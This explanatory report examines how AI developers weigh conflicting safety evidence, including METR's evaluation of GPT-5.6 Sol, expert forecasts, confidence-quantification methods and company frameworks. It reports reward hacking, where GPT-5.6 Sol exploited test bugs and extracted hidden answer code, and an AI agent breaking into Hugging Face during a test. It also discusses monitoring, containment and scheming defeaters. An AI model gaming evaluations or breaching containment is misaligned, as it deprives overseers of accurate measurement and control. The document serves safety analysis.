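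Trials with experts would be harder to run because, as Righetti points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that AI helps well-resourced teams depends on exercises like Anthropic's. Anthropic also treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but it says this is difficult to establish with full confidence. The classification is therefore a precaution and doesn't contradict the trial.

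### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Results can also disagree when they come from a single set of tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

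The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates describe the same model in the same tests, so a difference in version, tools or users can't explain the gap. The estimates differ because each handles cheating differently. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules. This probably understates the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. This overstates its skill at the intended tasks, although finding exploits is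 also a skill and could matter in a safety case about cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. A developer could follow METR's usual rule and publish only that figure, which would make the model look unremarkable. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement, so a developer couldn't use the 11.3 hours to argue that the model can't do work that takes a person several days.

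METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is compatible with an unreliable time horizon because it concerns a different claim and draws on different evidence.

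That evidence has its own weaknesses. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and METR's summary doesn't give them, so readers can't check what they support. The trend is a reasonable guide to an ordinary new model, but not to one that departs from the trend, which is the case that matters most for safety. METR had better evidence for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and could cite that measurement when it judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement.

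OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The trial of experienced software developers

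METR had already tried to explain a large disagreement one factor at a time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which programmers could use AI. Programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it.

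Almost all the other evidence had suggested the opposite. Models were doing well on coding benchmarks, and earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster. The programmers in the trial expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, while economists predicted 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent. Even after finishing the study, the programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

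Differences in the tasks and the people explain much of the conflict between METR's trial and the benchmarks and earlier experiments. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, and software scores the answers. One earlier experiment asked programmers to build a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. The programmers in METR's trial had an average of five years' experience on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and other developers usually reviewed their work to a high standard. AI helped these programmers less because they already knew the code well.

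Becker and colleagues listed 20 factors that might have caused the slowdown, including flaws in the experiment, and checked each against screen recordings, interviews and other data. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. For the other nine, the evidence was mixed, unclear or absent. This is more informative than a general remark that benchmarks are unrealistic, because a reader can see which explanations the researchers tested and which failed.

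The economists and machine learning experts, however, had received detailed information about the study and were forecasting the same outcome in the same setting. Their forecasts were wrong. The programmers were also wrong to believe that they had worked faster, so users' reports of how much a model helped them may be unreliable evidence for a safety case.

The 19 percent figure applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reported results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Another 47 programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

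METR calls these results very weak evidence for the size of any change. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so it probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people. METR thinks programmers in early 2026 probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier, and it is considering other methods, including shorter and more intensive experiments.

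### Why agreement can mislead

Before the first programmer trial, programmers, economists and machine learning experts all forecast that AI would speed up work. These forecasts may not have been independent, because all three groups could have seen the same impressive benchmarks and earlier studies. Becker and colleagues call the consensus "perhaps unsurprising" given those benchmark results. If people form their views from the same misleading evidence, adding more of them makes the consensus look stronger but no more likely to be right.

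A second source is useful to the extent that it could have exposed an error in the first. A developer can judge this by asking what the people behind each source had seen before they reached their conclusions, and whether one mistake could have affected all the sources.

The sources of biology evidence also depend on one another. Righetti writes that most experts had thought the risk was higher "from looking at the benchmark results alone", so their concern was partly based on the benchmarks. He also notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated across subjects, so five high scores may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five. His post isn't outside confirmation of the trial, because he helped run it. Parry's forecasters gave a much narrower range of risk estimates in the second survey, but by then they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They may have become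 more accurate, but their closer agreement isn't evidence of that.

AI systems that grade other AI systems create a newer form of the problem. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that AI judges may favour models from the same company. If a developer uses one of its models to grade another, both may have learned the same mistakes, so the grader may approve a wrong answer for the same reason the first model gave it.

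Agreement is more convincing when the sources could easily have disagreed. Hong and colleagues suspected that novices in their laboratory were not using the models to their full potential. Zhang and colleagues, using different people and tasks, found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. Together, these independent results give a developer good reason to doubt that a trial with untrained users shows the most a model can do.

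## Putting a number or a grade on the weight

A developer who knows why results disagree still has to judge how much weight to give each one. Safety engineers have proposed several ways to express that judgement as a probability, so that reviewers can see which assumptions it depends on. Critics say the figures can look more trustworthy than they are.

### Weight of evidence and confidence in a claim

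Weight of evidence is how strongly a result favours a claim over its denial. If C is the claim and E is the result, one measure of weight is the likelihood ratio:

P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

The ratio is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 means the result is four times as likely if the claim is true. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim, and a ratio of 1 gives no information. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good used the logarithm of the ratio, which lets analysts add the weights of independent results instead of multiplying their ratios.

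The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure puts the same comparison on a scale from −1 to +1:

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

Positive values favour the claim, negative values count against it, and zero means the result can't distinguish the claim from its negation. If the likelihood ratio is *r*, this measure equals (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), so both measures always rank results in the same order. Bloomfield and Rushby score the outdated validation of the test oracle at zero, because a good result was just as likely whether or not the oracle could handle the changed requirements.

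Neither measure accounts for how plausible the claim was before the test. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the prior odds, P(C)/P(not C), by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds, which convert into the posterior probability, P(C|E). Decision-makers want this probability, but it can be a poor guide to what the test contributed. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure that a model is harmless (odds of 19 to 1) and then gets a benchmark result with a likelihood ratio of 0.63. The odds fall to 12 to 1, and the developer is still 92 percent sure. A report that published only the 92 percent would make the benchmark look like support for a claim it had weakened. Barrett and colleagues therefore describe measures that compare the posterior with the prior, either by subtracting one from the other or by taking the logarithm of their ratio.

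Bloomfield and Rushby also find it easier to estimate how likely an observation is if a claim is true than how likely the claim is given the observation. For red teaming, a developer can sometimes measure the first probability by running Kaur's check on a reference model. If the red team succeeds 90 percent of the time on that model, the probability that it finds nothing when the capability is present is about 0.1.

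### An invented case with three conflicting results

In this invented case, a developer claims that a new model gives novices no material uplift, meaning it does not substantially improve their chances of making a biological weapon. Before testing, the developer gives the claim a probability of 0.70. The model then gets a high score on a biology benchmark, a red team fails to get dangerous help from it, and a panel of experts says it is worried.

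| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | −0.23 |
| Unsuccessful red team | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 | +0.38 |
| Worried expert panel | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.40 |

The benchmark score is only modest evidence against the claim, because a model that gives novices no real help could easily score high too. The red team's result supports the claim, but the developer assumes the team would miss real uplift 40 percent of the time.

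The prior odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If the three results are independent given whether the claim is true or false, the developer can multiply the prior odds by the three ratios to get 2.33 × 0.63 × 2.25 × 0.43 ≈ 1.42. Those odds correspond to a probability of about 0.59, down from 0.70 before the tests.

Now suppose the experts had read the benchmark score before they met. The developer then has to estimate how likely the panel is to worry after seeing a high score. That probability is perhaps 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false. The ratio is now 0.8, which gives posterior odds of 2.65 and a probability of 0.73 that the claim is true. The developer is more confident than before the tests, although the score, the red team's failure and the panel's statement are all unchanged.

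The conclusion reverses when the experts' ratio passes 0.704. Nobody can estimate such a ratio to three decimal places, so a developer who wanted a favourable answer could get one by assuming a little more dependence. A reviewer who can see the calculation can at least ask what the experts had read, and can also try other values. For example, if the red team would miss real uplift 60 percent of the time, confidence falls to 0.49 under one treatment and 0.64 under the other.

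Barrett and colleagues give a general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most support to a claim when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but not surprising if the claim is also true. They apply this to a company that monitors dark-web chat groups and reports from corporate security teams for new cyberattacks. The second source is valuable to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses.

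### Where the probabilities come from

Two projects from 2025 ask experts to derive these probabilities from benchmark scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a workshop in which experts translated performance on Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, into probabilities in a model of cyber risk. The paper calls this a preliminary demonstration and suggests repeating it with more participants, longer discussion and more rounds. It also proposes using the results for "indicative probability estimates" about future models.

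*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller procedure. Researchers pair each parameter of a risk model with a benchmark and choose five tasks from it to mark five levels of capability. Experts then estimate the parameter's value at each level, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. They first work alone, then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. The researchers combine the second set of estimates. The procedure follows an established protocol called IDEA, which is designed to reduce overconfidence. It takes a lot of work, because a risk model can have tens of parameters and each one needs five estimates.

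Both projects make explicit how much risk the experts infer from a given score, which a safety case may otherwise leave to the reader, but they don't show that the inference is right. The experts could be as wrong as the forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices, and most of the harms they estimate will never be tested in a trial that could correct them.

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of the others' answers and estimated again. This continued until the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, for at most five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed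 least.

The researchers validated the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All of them appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the study. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters on these questions. It was also wrong more often on questions where the copies disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

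The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber inability template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent, including the concern that developers have a reason not to shut a model down. It gave 19 percent to the eighth, the concern that models might scheme to get around the testers' fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs produced similar figures, with standard deviations of four to seven points.

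This validation gives little reason to trust the panel's figures for a safety case. The 100 questions were general forecasting questions. A forecaster who always gives cautious probabilities can also be well calibrated without knowing which events will happen. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same errors, whatever roles they play. Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the method preliminary and suggest combining models with human experts.

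### Combining confidence across an argument

A developer who wants one overall figure for a safety case has to combine its many claims. Barrett and colleagues tried this on an expanded fragment of the cyber template. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more. Each of these three claims needs a probability for its evidence and another for the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. The assumption that no delays occur between the steps needs a seventh probability.

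The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, assuming they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each probability from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The result is the lowest confidence that the seven probabilities allow, however the parts depend on one another. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative values, including 0.6 for the evidence on detection, the product method gives about 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts method gives zero.

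They then calculated what 95 percent confidence in the main claim would require. The seven doubts could total at most five percentage points, or about 0.7 points each, so the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in every part. The product method gives almost the same answer, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Few developers could justify 99.3 percent confidence that executives would withdraw a profitable product in a day. A full safety case also has many more parts than this fragment.

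Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods but no longer recommend them for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that both methods give very low confidence at the top of an argument and take almost no account of how the argument works. Barrett and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that a more thorough case can score worse simply because it states more claims. The newer approach chooses a formula according to how the claims relate. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with three claims that have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

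| How the claims relate | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average weighted by share (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.87 |
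| All remove largely the same doubts | Highest single value | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts about the same claim independently | Product of doubts, subtracted from 1 | 0.997 |

The choice of formula can therefore change the answer from 0.55 to 0.997. Bloomfield and Rushby also rework Barrett's fragment. They conclude that multiplying was correct, because each step depends on the success of the one before, and that the result is about 22 percent. Under their method, each part therefore still needs 99.3 percent confidence.

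The newer approach can also produce odd results. In one example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90 percent, their confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, and get 89.5 percent. They conclude that diverse evidence adds little when its independence is in doubt. But 89.5 percent is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, and a second favourable result shouldn't reduce confidence. Their own formula for overlapping evidence would give at least 95 percent.

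Even 95 percent confidence in a safety argument can leave a large risk. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the overall risk by multiplying the risk if the argument is right by the probability that it is right, doing the same for the case where it is wrong, and adding the two. As an invented example, suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million and is 95 percent confident in the argument. Suppose also that the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, or 500 times the developer's figure.

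### Belief functions and Bayesian networks

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. Belief functions, which come from Dempster-Shafer theory, distinguish these cases by dividing belief between "true", "false" and "could be either". *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light, assigning 0.2 of the belief to "on" and 0.5 to "off", and leaving 0.3 undecided.

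Their model for safety cases sets belief in "false" to zero, because they assume that the elements of a safety case can't be false. It then combines independent support as multiplying the doubts would, so two lines of evidence with confidences of 0.75 and 0.5 can give 0.875. The model handles conflicting evidence poorly, because a developer could record a worried expert panel only as a lack of support for the claim, even though the panel is giving a reason to think the claim is false.

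A Bayesian network handles dependence more directly. The analyst draws each uncertain variable as a node, adds arrows from the nodes that influence it, and specifies how likely each of its states is for every combination of those nodes' states. When the analyst fixes the value of one node, software updates the probabilities of the others. In the invented uplift case, an arrow from the benchmark score to the panel would record that the experts had read the score.

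Bloomfield and Rushby build such a network for software testing. Under their assumptions, correct software passes its tests 98.5 percent of the time and incorrect software passes 33 percent of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Software that passes is 99.5 percent likely to be correct, mostly because it was already about 98.5 percent likely to be correct before testing. By changing values in the network, they find that an unreliable test oracle partly explains the low ratio. If the developer first has to show that the specification is testable, the pass rate for incorrect software falls to 13 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and think the relationships among the values matter more than the values themselves.

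### The dispute over quantified confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques like these for NASA, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues. Proponents had mostly supported each technique with a single example that gave a plausible answer, so Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and varied them. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example wasn't suitable for varying.

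One belief-function technique was tested on an imagined system with 21 hazards, where the evidence about one hazard was strongly unfavourable. That evidence lowered belief that the developer had dealt with all the hazards only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. Relabelling 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, with the system and the evidence unchanged, lowered belief to 0.08 and made the argument unacceptable. If a technique gives so little weight to one bad result among many good ones, a long list of good benchmark scores could hide an alarming red-team finding.

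A technique based on Bayesian networks had a different fault. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85 percent to 0.1 percent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89 to 86 percent. Nobody who distrusted the list that much should be so confident in the system.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the techniques worked in practice. The most relevant experiment tested one technique against the judgments of 31 master's students, who rated arguments on a five-point verbal scale. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to set up the technique and to test it, and the students may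 have judged the arguments badly.

Graydon and Holloway propose stricter tests for techniques that measure confidence in an argument. People who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar answers, and acceptable arguments about the same system should get similar scores. Systems with higher scores should also have fewer accidents. Rerunning the panel of language models showed only that it gives similar answers each time. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence would be just as repeatable.

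Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Strong evidence that one hazard remained would stop the assessment before any calculation. They consider the example of regrouped hazards contrived, because real arguments tend to divide naturally and confidence in each part should change if the argument is divided differently. For the incomplete hazard list, their formula multiplies confidence in the argument by confidence in the list. The result is 76.5 percent when confidence in the list is 85 percent, and close to zero when it is 0.1 percent.

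This reply deals with most of the counterexamples but limits what the method can do, because reviewers have to resolve serious conflicts in the evidence before they calculate overall confidence. Likelihood ratios can still help with a disagreement over a single claim, as in the invented uplift case. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that most methods, including their new one, respond only weakly to one low value among many, so reviewers have to notice that value themselves. They answer the counterexamples with further worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments or historical studies.

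Practitioners are mostly sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

### Grades in words

Verbal grades avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.587, which is one reason DeepMind's reviewers withheld numbers. But people can agree on a word while meaning different things by it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, where conflicting interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to the failure. They also describe how numbers misled managers before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that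 understated the risk.

In the invented uplift case, a reviewer might say that the benchmark weakly disconfirms the claim, the red team moderately confirms it and the panel moderately disconfirms it. The overall grade would probably be "mixed" whether or not the experts had read the benchmark score. That grade describes the evidence fairly, but it hides the assumption about whether they had read it, which decides whether confidence in the claim rises or falls.

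A developer can combine the two approaches by defining each grade as a range of likelihood ratios, such as 2 to 5 for "moderate". It can then recalculate with other plausible values and report which changes would reverse the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues use rough probabilities similarly to decide which defeaters to investigate first. In the uplift case, the range from 0.59 to 0.73 would be more useful to a decision-maker than either figure alone, because the gap comes from what the panel had read. The developer could narrow the range by putting the same question to experts who haven't seen the score.

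## Deciding while the conflict remains

A developer often has to decide before anyone has resolved a conflict in the evidence. The invented uplift case ended with a probability between 0.59 and 0.73 that the model gives novices no material help, which leaves a 27 to 41 percent chance that it does help them. Whether the developer needs to narrow that range depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and *D* the loss from restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as:

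*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If *L* is a hundred times *D*, the threshold is about 1 percent, and the developer should restrict the model whichever end of the range is right. If *L* is only twice *D*, the threshold is 33 percent, which falls inside the range, so the decision depends on whether the experts had read the benchmark score before they met. However, nobody has a good estimate of *L* for a catastrophe that has never happened, and companies use simpler rules.

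### Three decision rules

A developer can follow a worst-result rule and act on the most worrying credible result. The high benchmark score is then enough to restrict the model even though the red team found nothing, and anyone who opposes the restriction has to show that the score isn't credible evidence of danger. The rule prevents reassuring results from outweighing evidence of a real danger, but it also produces false alarms, and more of them as testing becomes more thorough. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to run fewer tests or to give red-teamers less time. A developer can also find fault with the method behind every alarming result while accepting reassuring results from methods that are no better.

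A stricter option is to restrict the model until the developer has ruled the danger out. It differs from the worst-result rule when testing raises no alarm. Suppose a model shows little dangerous capability on the benchmark, the experts aren't worried, and a red team with only four days finds nothing. The worst-result rule allows the release, but the stricter option doesn't, because four days of red teaming can't rule the danger out. Under this option the developer bears the burden of proof, as it does in a safety case.

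A rule-out requirement can hold back a harmless model indefinitely, because no finite set of tests excludes a capability completely. Someone therefore has to state how much doubt is acceptable. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a critic's June 2026 essay on US policy, describes a case where nobody had. The US government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. According to the essay, nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to show to get approval, so every request for a general release would fail. A company that writes its own requirement can instead define the danger so narrowly that almost any test excludes it.

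The remaining option is to let a committee judge the evidence as a whole. A committee can consider what a mechanical rule ignores, such as nine tests that share one design or experts who had all read the same scores. But unless its charter assigns the burden of proof, each member can start from a different assumption. The committee can still wrongly approve or wrongly reject a system, and outsiders will struggle to learn from the mistake if they can't see which evidence decided the matter. Whoever appoints the members or writes the summary they read can also influence the result without changing the evidence.

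### What companies have written about conflicting evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels of capability: High, which would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, which would create a new kind of threat. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with cutoffs, chosen in advance, that indicate the model may have reached one of these levels. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results.

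OpenAI says the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its only example of such evidence is information about how robust the test methods were, which is close to supportability. OpenAI doesn't rank automated tests, red teaming and expert opinion, or tell the committee what to do when these conflict.

The order of the steps nevertheless favours automated tests. If the scores stay below the chosen levels, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further, so OpenAI may never consult the red-teamers who would have disagreed. This fits poorly with another passage in the framework, where OpenAI treats any single round of capability elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because a lower bound can't show that a model is harmless.

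OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the committee that assesses its models' risks. The chair makes any final decision the committee needs, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model. Leadership can also decide without the committee, although OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. This settles disagreements quickly, but it lets the people who want to release a product choose who judges its risks. OpenAI promises to document the committee's reasoning internally and to publish its own reasoning for major deployments. Neither promise specifically requires it to explain why one result outweighed another.

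OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) as an application of the earlier framework to specific legal duties. It repeats the wording on holistic judgement and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, because the company was "unable to rule out" that the model had done so. That is a rule-out requirement, but OpenAI presents it as an example of past caution and doesn't promise to apply it every time.

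The two documents also set different levels of harm. The older one concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. With the same conflict unresolved, a risk could therefore be acceptable under the older document but unacceptable under the newer one.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy for a model that reaches an alert threshold. Under that policy, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response plan. A worrying result is enough to start this process, but the quoted passage only identifies who approves the plan and doesn't explain how they should treat conflicting evidence.

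The same comparison quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic. In 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version relies on flexibility and a "strong argument". It provides for a risk report every three to six months and allows senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to veto major advances in capability. The blogger sees it as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and therefore as a matter of trust.

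A "strong argument" is a standard for the whole case and does not specify which result should prevail when two conflict. In practice, Anthropic has also used precaution, as when it classified Mythos 5.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Those conditions may never be met if a company always accepts the more reassuring result when evidence conflicts, because it will then conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards.

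### OpenAI's cyber classifications

OpenAI has publicly applied these rules to cyberattacks three times. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a Bloomberg brief from December 2025, reported that the company was already assuming that new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. To reach that threshold, a model must be able to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI said it applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Since the company was already assuming two months earlier that new models could pose a High risk, the label reveals little about how GPT-5.3-Codex performed.

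On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the basis for the determination as "preliminary evidence" and gives no test scores.

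The announcement came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the break-in to an unreleased model separate from Astra. The incident was strong evidence that OpenAI's containment could fail, but only indirect evidence of what Astra could do.

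As a precaution, OpenAI paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and it extended monitoring to all Astra activity that used tools. It estimated that the monitoring added 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Help Net Security also reports that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This applies a rule-out requirement to individual alerts.

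On September 1, OpenAI moved from its August position of "cannot rule out" to classifying Astra as Critical. The August position required only that the tests had failed to exclude the capability, whereas the new classification is a positive finding. To support it, OpenAI would need something like working attacks on a range of well-defended systems, produced without human help. The change may have made little difference to the safeguards, which OpenAI had already tightened in August. It matters more to outsiders, who can't tell from a label alone whether a company found a capability or merely failed to exclude it.

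OpenAI was also still rewriting its framework in August, while it was applying it. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The text contains no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the changes, but it was deciding how much protection would be enough while it wanted to finish and release the model.

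### Safety cases for training

OpenAI then proposed a more formal process in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28. The company argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

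Reviewers would examine evidence on three safeguards:

- **Alignment training:** checks of the training data and the automated graders, and measurements of whether the model recognises that it is being tested, with limits that would block the run.
- **Containment:** repeated red teaming of the isolated environments in which the model runs, and records of its actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** systems that catch most misaligned actions, and alerts that pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges them in time.

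An alert that someone has acknowledged may still be unresolved, so the automatic pause is a weaker protection than the 30-minute rule from August.

The guidelines also provide for a dissent report, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team writes it, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, each of whom can veto the training run.

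If each reviewer has a veto, an unresolved conflict stops the run unless they all accept the risk. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a dangerous run 30 percent of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve a dangerous run only 2.7 percent of the time, but at least one blocks a safe run 27 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, three reviewers are no better than one. OpenAI's reviewers would read the same safety case and work for the same company, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The dissent report is the best protection against shared errors, provided its author can see evidence that the training team did not select.

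IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that research heads and vice-presidents would be accountable for the runs they lead, including in their performance reviews. Leaders of the same rank hold one of the vetoes, so a company would need to make sure nobody reviews their own run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. The blogger considers OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

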